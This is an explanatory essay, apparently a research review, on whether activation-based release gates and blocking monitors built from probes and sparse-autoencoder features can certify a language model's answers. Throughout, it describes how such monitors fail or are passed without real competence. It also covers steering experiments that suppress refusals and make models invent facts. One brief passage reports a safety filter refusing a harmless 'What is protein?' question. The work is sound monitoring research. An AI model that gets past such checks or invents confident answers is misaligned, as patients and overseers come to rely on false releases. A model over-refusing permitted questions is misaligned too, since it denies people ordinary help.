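# Can a model pass an activation-threshold gate without the competence the gate assumes?

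## What a release gate is and what it assumes

A release gate is a safeguard that lets a language model's answer out only when a chosen signal inside the model exceeds a threshold. In some proposed gates, the signal stands for a concept. Researchers can find patterns in a model's internal numbers that tend to appear when the text concerns a topic such as taxation or threats, and these gates would treat such a pattern as evidence that the model can handle the question. This is appealing because a wrong answer often reads as well as a right one, but the internal numbers, which the model computes anyway, might differ.

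Whether the gate works depends on whether the activation pattern can appear without the competence it is meant to indicate. Competence here means the ability to answer correctly across a stated range of cases, including reworded and unfamiliar ones. A model lacks this competence if it answers a textbook question correctly but fails when a patient asks the same thing in her own words.

### Activations, features and probes

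A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and runs them through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, from the previous layer's lists. Qwen 2.5 7B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba, has 28 layers and computes 3,584 activations per token in each, so a 500-token answer produces about 50 million activations. The model turns the last layer's activations into a probability for each possible next token.

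A feature is a direction or unit in a model's activations that people interpret as standing for a concept. Individual activations rarely have a meaning a person could name. One simple way to find a feature direction is to run the model on passages that show the concept and passages that don't, average the activations in each group, and subtract the second average from the first. A new passage scores high if its activations point in the resulting direction.

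A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds features without any list of concepts to look for. It is a separate network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features out of many thousands. If h is the list of activations at one token, the SAE computes

f = TopK(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

Here f holds one value per feature, and ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction of h from f. Training adjusts the weights W and b so that ĥ comes close to h. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) describes a variant called TopK, which keeps the k largest feature values and sets the rest to zero. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) trained an SAE for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The SAE has about 512,000 features, of which 64 are active at any one token. Training does not refer to concepts, so people name a feature afterwards by looking at the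 passages where it is active.

A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to predict a label that people supply, such as "this request is an attack" or "this answer is correct". It usually uses the formula p = σ(w·h + b), where w is a list of learned weights and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Tillman and Mossing built a probe for correct answers from factual questions that are hard for GPT-4o. They sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions where all five were right or all five were wrong, so a probe can do well by recognising the sort of question the model fails on, without using any information about the particular answer.

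Researchers usually grade probes by AUROC, the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends heavily on which negatives the researchers chose, and it does not measure how well a probe performs at any particular threshold.

### The rule, and a drug question

The gate releases an answer x if a(x) ≥ t, where a(x) is the score and t is the threshold. To define a(x), the builder has to choose a layer, a feature, the tokens to look at, and a way to combine many values into one.

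In a hypothetical example, a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks an AI medical assistant whether she can add ibuprofen for a sore knee. The assistant drafts an answer, and an SAE turns the activations at the draft's tokens into features. The score a(x) is the highest value that the feature labelled "drug interaction" reaches on any of those tokens. If the score is at least t, the patient sees the draft. Otherwise, the question goes to a pharmacist.

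A correct draft warns her that the combination raises the risk of bleeding. An incorrect draft could discuss metabolism and clotting in fluent pharmacological language and conclude that the pair is safe. Both drafts are equally about a drug interaction, so there is no obvious reason for the feature to be weaker in the incorrect one. An incorrect answer that passes the gate is a false release.

### Four assumed steps

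Whoever builds the gate must make four assumptions to infer from a high score that the answer is right. Each assumption could fail separately, and a different test applies to each.

| Assumption | In the drug example | Test that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The feature stands for the concept | The feature follows interactions, whatever the drug names and jargon around them | Whether words alone activate the feature, or whether a trained probe responds to wording and jargon |
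| The concept is represented in this case | The feature is active because the model is processing how these two drugs act together | Whether a model can raise the concept on request |
| The model uses the concept to produce the answer | The draft would change if the feature were absent | Whether wrong answers occur with the right concepts active |
| The answer is therefore right | The draft gives the correct advice | Whether the score follows correctness or only familiarity |

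A feature's name is an interpretation. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) score the features of an SAE for the image model CLIP on interpretability and usefulness and discard those that fall short, because an SAE does not guarantee meaningful features. Even a sensible name can mislead. If every passage that activates a feature comes from a prescribing leaflet, "drug interaction" and "leaflet language" describe it equally well. Leaflet language would be a surface cue, meaning a word, phrase or style that often accompanies competent answers but can occur without competence.

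In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to the drug example. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 patient cases and had it write a free-text triage response to each. Physicians had judged 144 of the cases hazardous, nine of them because of a drug interaction. A probe on the model's activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of up to 0.982. The model's responses flagged 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45%. When the researchers used a better program to interpret the responses, the figure rose to 73%.

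They present this as a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does, but subtracting a detection rate from an AUROC doesn't mean much because they are different quantities. The underlying point still holds. On the better count, the model missed about 39 hazards. Even if all the probe's ranking errors fell on those 39, it would still rank them above harmless cases about 93% of the time. So a gate that used this probe's score, with a threshold that separates hazards from harmless cases, would probably release most of those wrong answers.

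It's less clear that the probe was detecting hazards, because some of its 0.982 AUROC probably comes from writing style. One physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A score that only told these two sources apart would reach an AUROC of 0.83 on this dataset. The probe also reached 0.954 as early as layer 3, where activations tend to stay close to the input words.

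A model may represent a concept without using it. A signal is grounded when it is active because of the computation that produces the correct answer, not because of something that merely accompanies that computation. Correlations cannot show whether a signal is grounded, so researchers intervene on the model. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) points out that SAE features suit this purpose because researchers can switch off a single feature and see whether the output changes. Basu and colleagues tried the opposite, setting the top 20 of 3,695 hazard-associated SAE features to the level typical of correctly flagged cases. The model still missed all 79 hazards it had missed before and still flagged the 65 it had flagged.

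Taken at face value, that means thousands of features can accompany a concept while the leading ones have no effect on the answer. But the SAE was weak. It was trained on only 62,662 tokens, and an average of 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active per token, which is not very sparse. A better SAE might have found features that affect the answer.

The inference from use to correctness has the least support. A model can work through the interaction between two drugs and get the pharmacology wrong. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) argues that activations must encode whether to refuse or make something up, because the model makes that decision internally, but that the model need not represent correctness, which is a relation between the output and the world. In those experiments, a probe on activations beat the best predictor built from the prompt alone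 by 2.4 percentage points, which is within the noise, and did 2.5 points worse on obscure questions.

Activations may still carry some information about whether a model's answer will be correct. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a probe that used activations from 48 tokens into the model's reasoning, before it had stated an answer, to predict whether the eventual answer would be correct. The probe's AUROC was 0.758. The test was small (412 answers, 45 of them incorrect), and in a few cases the model had already stated its answer in a format that the filter missed. The probe was also trained on correctness labels, and a "drug interaction" feature is not, so there is little reason to expect the feature to predict correctness as accurately.

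### Blocking monitors fail in the other direction

Developers have mostly deployed blocking monitors rather than release gates. A blocking monitor stops or escalates an output when an internal signal chosen to represent something bad exceeds a threshold.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a probe that scores every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model writes. If the score is high enough, a second classifier that uses more compute examines the exchange, and the system decides whether to refuse based on a weighted combination of the two scores. During a month of shadow deployment on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes probes trained to detect requests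 for help with cyberattacks, and reports that the findings informed the misuse probes now running in Gemini. OpenAI has activation classifiers that can stop GPT-5.6 partway through an unsafe answer.

The two designs share their machinery, and it is tempting to carry the results across. But the costly error sits on opposite sides.

| | Signal too low | Signal too high |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking monitor | A harmful output gets through | The monitor stops a harmless output |
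| Release gate | The gate withholds a correct answer | An incorrect answer gets through |

A signal that is too high is a nuisance in a blocking monitor but dangerous in a release gate, because it can let a model pass without the competence the gate assumes. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports a case of the nuisance, in which the question "What is protein?" was enough for Anthropic's safety filters to downgrade a conversation with Claude Fable 5.

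Kramár and colleagues tested the Gemini probes for false alarms on ordinary traffic and on "hard negatives", harmless security questions that superficially resemble attacks. The probe they selected raised a false alarm on 0.7% of short ordinary prompts, 6.7% of short hard negatives and 11.5% of multi-turn ones. Vocabulary close to the target concept therefore made a false alarm about ten times as likely on short prompts. When they set the threshold, they gave errors on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on hard negatives a weight of 2. Those weights are sensible for a monitor, because occasionally refusing a security student does limited harm. But a release gate's hard negative is the fluent wrong answer about warfarin, which the gate exists to catch, so a builder who copied the weights would give the most important error the lowest weight.

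Evidence from blocking monitors is still useful, because their false-alarm rates on hard negatives give a reasonable first estimate of how readily a similar probe activates on the right words alone. Their miss rates, and how well they resist people who try to keep the signal low, relate to a different error.

### Rules over several concepts

A gate might work better if it required several concepts at once. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that evaluates rules of this kind. It defines 23 "cognitive elements", such as making a threat or discussing taxation, and trains a small network on activations to detect each one at every token. Logical rules then combine the elements. Under the phishing rule, for example, the system refuses if the model is creating content and is also either directing someone to click or hand over something, or dealing in personal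 information. On nine kinds of misuse with Mistral-7B, a small open model, the rules reached an average AUROC of 0.99 with almost no false alarms, even on harmless conversations about closely related topics. However, a model wrote the test conversations, and on one set of natural conversations the false-alarm rate was 8.8%.

GAVEL's rules block. Someone could reverse one and write "release if drug interaction and dosage and patient history", which would look stricter than the single-feature gate, but two of GAVEL's design choices would cause problems. First, Rozenfeld and colleagues count an element as present if it appears at any token within a window, which typically spans the whole conversation. This is cautious in a blocking rule, but in a release rule it means that a passing mention of dosage satisfies that condition for the rest of the conversation. Second, they collected their training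 examples by instructing the model to think about an element while revising a sentence, which gave more accurate detectors than feeding in example sentences. This works because activations for a concept respond to an instruction to think about it, which also makes them weaker evidence of competence.

SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (July 2026) still described GAVEL as a research project. *ConceptGuard* (2025) builds logical guardrails from SAE features, which is closer to the gate in the drug example, but it also aims to block harmful output.

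### Release gates that exist

Several research systems decide before generation whether a model should answer or abstain. *HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest tested system to a full release gate, one that also checks the finished answer. It is designed for small models that run on local hardware, with no larger model available to take over hard questions. One probe uses the activations at the end of the prompt to estimate whether the model will answer correctly. A second uses the activations at the end of the answer to estimate whether that answer is correct. If the second estimate falls below a threshold, the system sends the question to a person.

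On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, the probe on the finished answer reached an AUROC of 0.83 and the probe on the prompt reached 0.63. A classifier that saw only the question's text reached 0.53, so on these questions the activations add information that the wording lacks. Alkiek and colleagues got the 0.83 partly by fine-tuning the model so that its activations would predict correctness, which added 0.12. At its chosen threshold, the system deferred 8.7% of the MedQA questions and removed 32% of the wrong answers it would otherwise have delivered, nearly four times what random deferral would remove. It still released about two-thirds of the wrong answers, which amounts to a wrong answer on roughly one question in ten.

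HARISSA's signal estimates correctness and is based on graded answers, so it avoids most of the assumptions that a concept gate needs. Infinitus' *Using concept activation vectors as semantic filters in production* describes a concept gate in something like commercial use. The company looks for reports of medical harm in transcripts of healthcare phone calls. A language model flags passages that might report a patient's death, and the gate passes only those whose activations lie far enough along a learned "patient death" direction. In an experiment, this removed 95.65% of the false alarms and lost very few real reports. Infinitus names drug interactions as a concept it could add in the same way. But the activations come from a separate embedding model, and the gate checks whether the passage mentions a death. Nobody has to infer from the score that a model can answer a question well, as they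 would in the warfarin case.

A search found no deployed gate that treats concept features as evidence of competence, but a company could be using one without having described it publicly.

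## Deciding whether the gate measures familiarity or correctness

Whoever builds a release gate has to decide what its score should predict before choosing a layer or a threshold. For most purposes, the score should predict whether the answer is correct, not whether its subject is familiar to the model. A name is familiar if the training data mentioned that drug, person or place often enough for the model to process it differently from a name that never appeared there. A model can be wrong about something familiar, even though models tend to answer better about things their training data covered well. Familiarity is easy to find in activations, but a score is evidence only for the distinction that someone labelled when building it.

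### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for SAE features that separate names a model can recall facts about from names it can't. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had Google's Gemma 2 models complete facts about them, such as who directed *12 Angry Men*. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got all of them wrong. They dropped the rest.

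For every SAE feature, they then computed a separation score at the last token of the name:

s = (share of known entities where the feature is active) − (share of unknown entities where it is active)

They did this separately for players, films, cities and songs, and picked the feature whose worst score across the four types was highest. This ruled out features that worked only for basketball players. Reversing the subtraction gave them an unknown-entity feature, which is active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

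Changing these features affected whether the chat version of Gemma 2 2B answered questions. When the researchers added a large amount of the unknown-entity direction, the model refused almost every question in a test on unknown entities, and it also refused a question about a famous player. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals slightly. In one example, the model then invented details about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had declined to discuss without the added direction.

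Neither feature would make a good target for a release gate. The label "known" requires only two correct facts, so a player can count as known while the model gets his birthplace wrong. Language models of this kind also process text from left to right, so a feature read at a name can't depend on the words after it. If a patient writes "I take warfarin. Can I add ibuprofen?", the features at "warfarin" are the same as if she had gone on to ask who discovered it.

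To predict wrong answers, Ferrando and colleagues ran a new search with new labels. They excluded refusals, split the remaining answers into correct and incorrect, and compared features at a token after the whole question. The best feature in Gemma 2B, an earlier model, is active on text about undisclosed or uncertain facts, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. It predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732, which is better than chance but a weak basis for releasing medical advice.

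A familiarity feature can also be active when the model knows almost nothing about the subject. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how this happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline are active by default. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates "known entity" features, which suppress them, and the model answers. A question about "Michael Batkin", a name the model doesn't recognise, leaves them active, and the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model claimed that Batkin plays chess.

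Anthropic found that the same misfire can happen without any intervention. When the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person, the known-entity feature can still suppress the refusal, and the model makes something up. So a model can pass a gate based on at least this kind of feature without the competence the gate assumes. However, Anthropic gives no rate for these misfires, and its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

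It is less clear how much familiarity features affect a model's behavior in ordinary use. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, retested the Gemma 2 2B features and reproduced the separation, with an AUROC of 0.874 for the known-entity feature and 0.745 for the unknown-entity one. They also reproduced the steering effect, raising the share of questions the model declined from 33% to 79%. But the steering pushed the feature far above any value it took on their unmodified prompts. When they set it to a high value within its natural range, the share rose by only 1.5 points, which is within the noise.

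Their test of the known-entity feature is more directly relevant to a gate. They asked 500 questions twice, once with an entity's common name and once with a rare alias (for example, "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F"). The common name raised the feature's value and improved accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying all the activations at the name's last token from the common-name prompt into the alias prompt recovered 10.6 of those points. Copying only the feature's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points. The feature rises when the model is better able to answer, but at that token it contributes little or nothing to the answer, so it isn't grounded.

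### Familiarity and correctness on the same entities

In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) measured both familiarity and correctness in four sizes of Bielik, a Polish language model. Brzezinka asked the models who various people were, including 42 famous athletes and 42 invented ones. In every size, a probe on the activations separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of at least 0.99.

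Correctness was far behind familiarity. Brzezinka sampled five answers per athlete and counted an athlete as fully correct only if all five passed. From the smallest model to the largest, the counts were 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 famous athletes. Some failures came from answers that hit a length limit, but even a more lenient rubric raised the counts only to 6, 16, 24 and 33. The smaller models typically identified the person correctly but invented achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. A perfect familiarity gate on the smallest model would release answers about all 42 athletes, but the model would be reliably right about six at most.

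Famous names are easy to tell from invented ones, so the follow-up, Brzezinka's *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), used a finer scale. Its dataset has 1,200 real Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians, sorted into ten equal groups by Wikipedia pageviews, plus 240 invented names. The invented names follow Polish word formation and have about as many tokens as the real ones. Brzezinka ran twelve models from four families (Bielik, PLLuM, Gemma-4 and Qwen3) and read each model's activations at the last token of the question, before it began to answer.

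The gating test used the largest model in each family and 320 entities, 80 of them invented. The probe had been trained on other entities from the dataset, each labeled real or invented. Brzezinka then checked how well the same probe score predicted whether most of the model's five answers about a real entity were wrong.

| Model | AUROC, real or invented name | AUROC, wrong or right answer |
|---|---|---|
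| Bielik 11B | 0.934 | 0.764 |
| PLLuM 12B | 0.903 | 0.722 |
| Gemma-4 12B | 0.871 | 0.409 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.859 | 0.914 |

The probe did well in every model on the target it was trained for, but a classifier that used only the letters of the name reached 0.786. Using the activations improves on that score by only 0.07 to 0.15.

The results on wrong answers vary widely. Qwen3's 0.914 is the best figure in the column, but the model was mostly right about only 7 of the 240 real entities, so the estimate depends on how the probe happened to rank those seven. PLLuM was mostly right about 25 of them.

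Gemma-4's 0.409 comes from how its answers were labeled and doesn't show that the model does worse on familiar names. Gemma-4 is the only one of the four models that declines to answer, and it declined 533 of 1,200 times on real entities. The grader, another language model, could only choose between correct and incorrect, and it marked most refusals correct. (Brzezinka puts the share at about 88%, although a later recheck found 327 of 543, or 60%.) Gemma-4 refused mostly on unfamiliar names, so names with low familiarity scores tended to be labeled correct. Better-known names had higher scores but often got wrong answers, which reversed the ranking.

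The test is still inconclusive with the refusals removed. Gemma-4 answered questions about 149 entities and was mostly right about 13 of them, too few to estimate an AUROC in either direction. A gate builder could easily repeat the mistake, because a grader with only two options will probably accept a safe reply like "please ask your pharmacist".

### Risk, coverage and calibration

An abstention gate decides which questions a system answers and which it declines. Researchers usually grade a gate with a risk-coverage curve. They sort the questions by score and let the system answer the highest-scoring ones first. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A good gate keeps risk low until coverage gets high.

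The area under this curve, AURC, reduces it to one number. If rₖ is the error rate among the k highest-scoring questions, then

AURC = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

A lower AURC is better. Suppose a model gets two of four questions right. If the gate ranks the two right answers first, the error rates for the top one, two, three and four answers are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/2, and their average, the AURC, is 0.21. If it ranks the right answers last, the AURC is 0.79. A random order gives 0.5 on average, the same as the model's error rate.

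Brzezinka compared the probe with semantic entropy, a standard method that looks at whether a model's answers agree with each other. The system samples several answers to the same question (five here), and another language model groups them by meaning. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the score is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

H is 0 if all five answers mean the same thing, and log 5, or about 1.61, if all five differ. A model that makes the same mistake every time also scores near 0, so detecting wrong answers recalled from real associations requires a separate test.

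| Model | Error rate with no gate | AURC, familiarity probe | AURC, semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 0.841 | 0.701 | 0.697 |
| PLLuM 12B | 0.922 | 0.852 | 0.811 |
| Gemma-4 12B | 0.600 | 0.712 | 0.381 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.978 | 0.923 | 0.944 |
| Mean | 0.835 | 0.797 | 0.708 |

Nearly all of semantic entropy's clear lead over the probe in mean score comes from Gemma-4, where the grader counted refusals as right answers. Without Gemma-4, the means are nearly equal, at 0.825 for the probe and 0.817 for semantic entropy. When Brzezinka looked only at the questions Gemma-4 answered, AURC ranged from 0.83 to 0.93 against an error rate of 0.90, so no gate helped much.

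AURC can't get near zero when most answers are wrong. With 7 right answers among 320 questions, even a perfect ranking would score about 0.90, so the probe's 0.923 on Qwen3 is better than it looks. But the test also favored the probe. The reported error rates are only possible if the test included the 80 invented names, which are the cases the probe had been trained to catch.

The methods differ a lot in how much computation they need. The probe needs one pass over the question. Semantic entropy needs five full answers and a call to another model, so it can't be used until the model has answered. Brzezinka counted passes and answers but didn't measure running time.

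A gate builder may also want the score to be a usable probability, so that about 90% of drafts scored 0.9 are right. Expected calibration error measures how far a score is from this. It sorts cases into bins by predicted probability, finds the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. As a predictor of wrong answers, the familiarity probe had a calibration error between 0.41 and 0.64, which is unsurprising because its probabilities referred to whether the name was real.

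Brzezinka then fitted a curve that converts the probe's score into a probability of a wrong answer, and the calibration error fell to between 0.000 and 0.063. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because calibration only helps if the score also ranks right answers above wrong ones. The 0.000 was for Qwen3, and a rule that gave every Qwen3 answer a 98% chance of being wrong would have the same calibration error but would be useless for choosing which answers to release.

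### Raising familiarity directly

Brzezinka also tested whether familiarity affects what the model does. The test used the athletes from the earlier study and Gemma-4 12B, since the other model families never refused. Brzezinka took the direction from obscure and invented athletes to famous ones at one layer, and added it while the model wrote.

The unmodified model refused 73% of questions about obscure and invented athletes. When familiarity was raised far enough, it refused none of them and wrote fluent biographies. Lowering familiarity raised refusals about famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Shifts of the same size in random directions never produced a refusal and often turned the output to nonsense, so the effect isn't just a result of disturbing the model.

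The change gave the model no new information about these athletes and only removed its tendency to decline to answer. If familiarity is wrongly high in ordinary use, a gate based on it would open just when the model became less likely to refuse. A builder who relies on the model's refusals as a backup could find that the gate and the refusals fail on the same questions.

I wouldn't put the case more strongly than that for natural text, and neither does the evidence.

 

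Brzezinka changed the activations at every token the model wrote, tested one model on one kind of entity, and built the direction from the same athletes used in the test. Che and Li found that natural values of a similar feature barely affected refusals, which suggests the effect is small in practice. However, the famous athletes that Gemma-4 declined to describe without any steering were mostly those with the lowest familiarity (AUROC 0.955). A builder can easily check this by counting how often the model refuses on questions where the gate would have released a wrong answer.

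### The case for a familiarity gate

Familiarity is still worth measuring because the score does more than track fame, which anyone can look up. After Brzezinka controlled for pageviews and entity type, familiarity still predicted wrong answers in both Bielik (p = 0.013) and Qwen3 (p < 0.001). In Bielik, the share of correct answers rose from 6% in the least popular group to 68% in the most popular, so a signal that follows familiarity carries information about accuracy.

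Acting before the model answers is also an advantage, because a system that detects an unfamiliar drug name can look it up in an interaction database instead of letting the model guess. It also avoids generating an unreliable draft. Among the gates that act this early, the probe was the best or effectively tied for best on three of the four models.

Many models also fail to act on familiarity themselves. Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 never refused in 1,600 answers each, even when the question was about invented people. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in Gemma 2 2B. A probe perfectly separated 50 invented entities from 50 real ones, yet the model made up an answer about 70% of the time on a set of 100 invented entities. An external gate could use this unused information. But some of it is in the name itself, since the size of the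 name's input vector, before any layer had processed it, classified 83% of the entities correctly.

The score measures familiarity more finely in some models than in others. In Bielik and PLLuM, which had extra training on Polish, it rose with popularity (average correlations between 0.28 and 0.57). In Gemma-4 and Qwen3 the correlation was at most 0.11, so the score separated real names from invented ones but was a poor measure of how well known the real ones were. The extra training seems to explain the difference, since it raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in one PLLuM model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in another. A hospital that switches models would therefore have to test the gate again.

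None of this helps with the warfarin question, because warfarin and ibuprofen are both very common drugs and a familiarity gate would release both the correct draft and the dangerous one. Familiarity is a poor reason to release an answer, although it is a reasonable way to decide when to look something up.

### Writing the target for the drug example

The builder of the drug gate could choose among several targets, and each needs different labels.

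| Target | Cases to label | What a high score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Passages about drug interactions, and other passages | The draft is about a drug interaction |
| Familiarity | Real drug names, and invented ones | The model has probably met this drug name |
| Question-level correctness | Questions the model usually gets right, and ones it usually gets wrong | The model tends to do well on questions like this |
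| Draft-level correctness | Drafts that pharmacists accept, and drafts they reject | This draft is probably right |

Only draft-level correctness matches the decision a release gate has to make. It helps to define this correctness in a sentence that a pharmacist can mark true or false for a single draft, such as "The draft names the main risk of taking these two drugs together, gives advice that agrees with our interaction reference, and contains nothing that could harm this patient." The builder should also write down the range of cases, such as adults who ask in their own words about two drugs from a fixed list.

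The range of labelled questions matters because a probe trained to predict correctness on one kind of question doesn't always work on another. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on trivia questions to predict, before the model answered, whether it would be right. The probes also worked on questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals, where they predicted correctness better than either the model's stated confidence or a classifier based on the question's text. On grade-school maths problems, they were close to chance. So a probe trained on questions like "can I take these together?" may fail on "how many millilitres for a 14 kg child?", and a builder who wants the gate to cover dosing has to label dosing questions.

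Expert labels cost money, but the number needed may be manageable. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got robust results from 160 labelled questions, and 2,560 did as well as the full set of about 48,500. Medical advice labelled draft by draft could require more examples.

The label set also needs examples where familiarity and correctness differ. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* describes the same problem with dates. If a test combines easy older questions with questions about events after the model's training data ended, "correct" and "old" become nearly the same label, and a probe can succeed by detecting the year. The paper addresses this by adding obscure older questions that the model gets wrong, then testing the probe on older questions alone. The drug set needs common pairs that the model gets wrong and rare pairs that it gets right, and the builder should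 report results for the common pairs separately.

An even sharper comparison uses several drafts of the same answer. The builder samples, say, ten drafts per question, keeps the questions with both right and wrong drafts, and measures how often the gate scores a right draft above a wrong one to the same question, counting ties as half. Any score that depends only on the question, including the familiarity of the drug names, gets exactly 0.5 on this test. Tillman and Mossing trained their probe for correct answers only on questions where all five samples agreed, which excludes the cases this comparison needs.

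Graders should record in one column whether the draft answers, declines or stays vague, and in another whether it is correct, but only if it answers. For vague drafts, they could use the rule from *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (Li and Shi, 2026), which measured which people and tools language models recognise. The paper gave credit only for a specific, correct fact that the model couldn't have guessed from the question. "Check with your doctor before combining medicines" would get no credit, because it is true of almost any pair. The paper also applied the same grading to invented people and tools, which received credit at most 2% of the time. A few invented drugs would provide the same check here, since the rubric is too loose if graders accept advice about a drug that doesn't exist.

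Automatic keyword labels are risky. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) compared them with labels from two strong language models that judged each answer's conclusion. The keyword labels marked 15.7% of answers as correct, while the stricter model judges marked only 5.5%. Under the keyword labels, a probe predicted "correct" with an AUROC of 0.856, but ten simple measurements of the visible answer, such as its length and format, reached 0.870. Under the stricter labels, the simple measurements beat the probe by 12 to 13 points in one model. A drug label such as "mentions bleeding" would have the same flaw, because a draft can mention bleeding and still call the combination safe.

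A pharmacist should therefore grade the drafts, and a second pharmacist should grade a sample without seeing the first one's marks. Raw agreement can overstate how reliable the grading is when most answers get the same grade. In Brzezinka's follow-up study, a second language model agreed with the first on 89.8% of answers, but agreement corrected for chance was 0.65, where 1 is perfect.

Finally, the builder should train a simple classifier on the text of the question and the draft, using the same labels and the same training and test split as the probe. If this classifier ranks the drafts as well as the probe does, the activations add nothing, and the text classifier is the better gate because people can inspect what it responds to.

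## Testing whether words alone activate a feature

A concept gate relies on its feature responding to the concept and not to the words that usually come with it. Testing this requires text that contains only one of the two. For example, a "drug interaction" feature should stay low on a notice that the pharmacy's interaction checker is down for maintenance, but it should be high on "these two together can make you bleed more easily".

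The most detailed test of this kind concerns reasoning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested SAE features that are more active on text where a model reasons step by step than on other text. Step-by-step text has a recognisable style, with frequent use of "wait", "let's" and "first, I need to", so a feature that detects only the style would show the same pattern. Earlier studies had interpreted such features as representing reasoning, and a gate builder might do the same, since a model that is reasoning about a question seems more likely to get it right.

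### Three criteria

Ma and colleagues count something as a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria:

- Specificity: the feature is reliably active on text that involves reasoning, and much less active on other text.
- No response to mere phrases: it stays low on text that contains phrases like "therefore" or "let us consider" but no reasoning.
- Stability under paraphrase: it stays about the same when someone changes the vocabulary, tone or layout and leaves the logic intact.

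A release gate releases answers it should withhold if its feature responds to phrases alone, and it withholds good answers in unusual wording if the feature's activation changes under paraphrase.

### Choosing candidates by contrast

The researchers found candidate features by comparing reasoning text with general text. For the reasoning text, they used worked solutions to hard maths problems and, separately, step-by-step answers to general questions. The general text came from the Pile, a large text collection. They sampled 1,000 texts from each collection and cut each text to 64 tokens. A feature's score on a text was its highest activation at any token, which is also how the hypothetical drug gate computes a(x).

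They then ranked every feature by Cohen's d, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations:

d = (m₁ − m₂) / s

Here m₁ is the feature's average score on reasoning text and m₂ its average on other text. The pooled standard deviation s combines the spread within the two groups:

s² = ((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)

If a feature averages 10 on reasoning text and 6 on other text, and scores in both groups have a standard deviation of 5, d is 0.8. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A gate needs more separation between the groups than these labels suggest. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, a d of 0.8 corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.71.

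The 100 features with the largest d became the candidates. The main experiments covered 14 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, using two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Across these combinations, the candidates' average d ranged from 0.675 to 1.043. Eight other runs used older models or other ranking methods. In one, the researchers ranked features by AUROC, and the top 100 averaged only 0.667. The typical candidate was therefore a poor detector of reasoning text even before anyone looked for counterexamples.

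### Inserting a few words

The next step tests the second criterion. For each candidate, Ma and colleagues listed the tokens, pairs and triples at which the feature had its highest average value in the reasoning texts. They inserted some of these into non-reasoning texts in eight ways and measured how much the feature's value rose. For example, they put three top tokens (about 5% of a 64-token text) at the front, scattered them through the text, or added them along with the words that usually come before them.

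They recomputed d between 500 altered and 500 unaltered texts, and classified each feature by its largest effect from any of the eight methods. The last column adds up their counts for the 14 main combinations. It covers 1,400 candidates, and a feature counts twice if both reasoning datasets selected it.

| Class | Effect of the inserted words | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | d of at least 0.8 | 44% |
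| Partially token-driven | d from 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | d from 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Context-dependent | d below 0.2, or not statistically significant | 26% |

Between 45% and 90% of the candidates in each main combination responded to the inserted words. The paper's abstract gives this range for all 22 runs, but the range in the appendices is 43% to 96%. The lowest figures come from the older Gemma 2 models, where most of the effects were weak.

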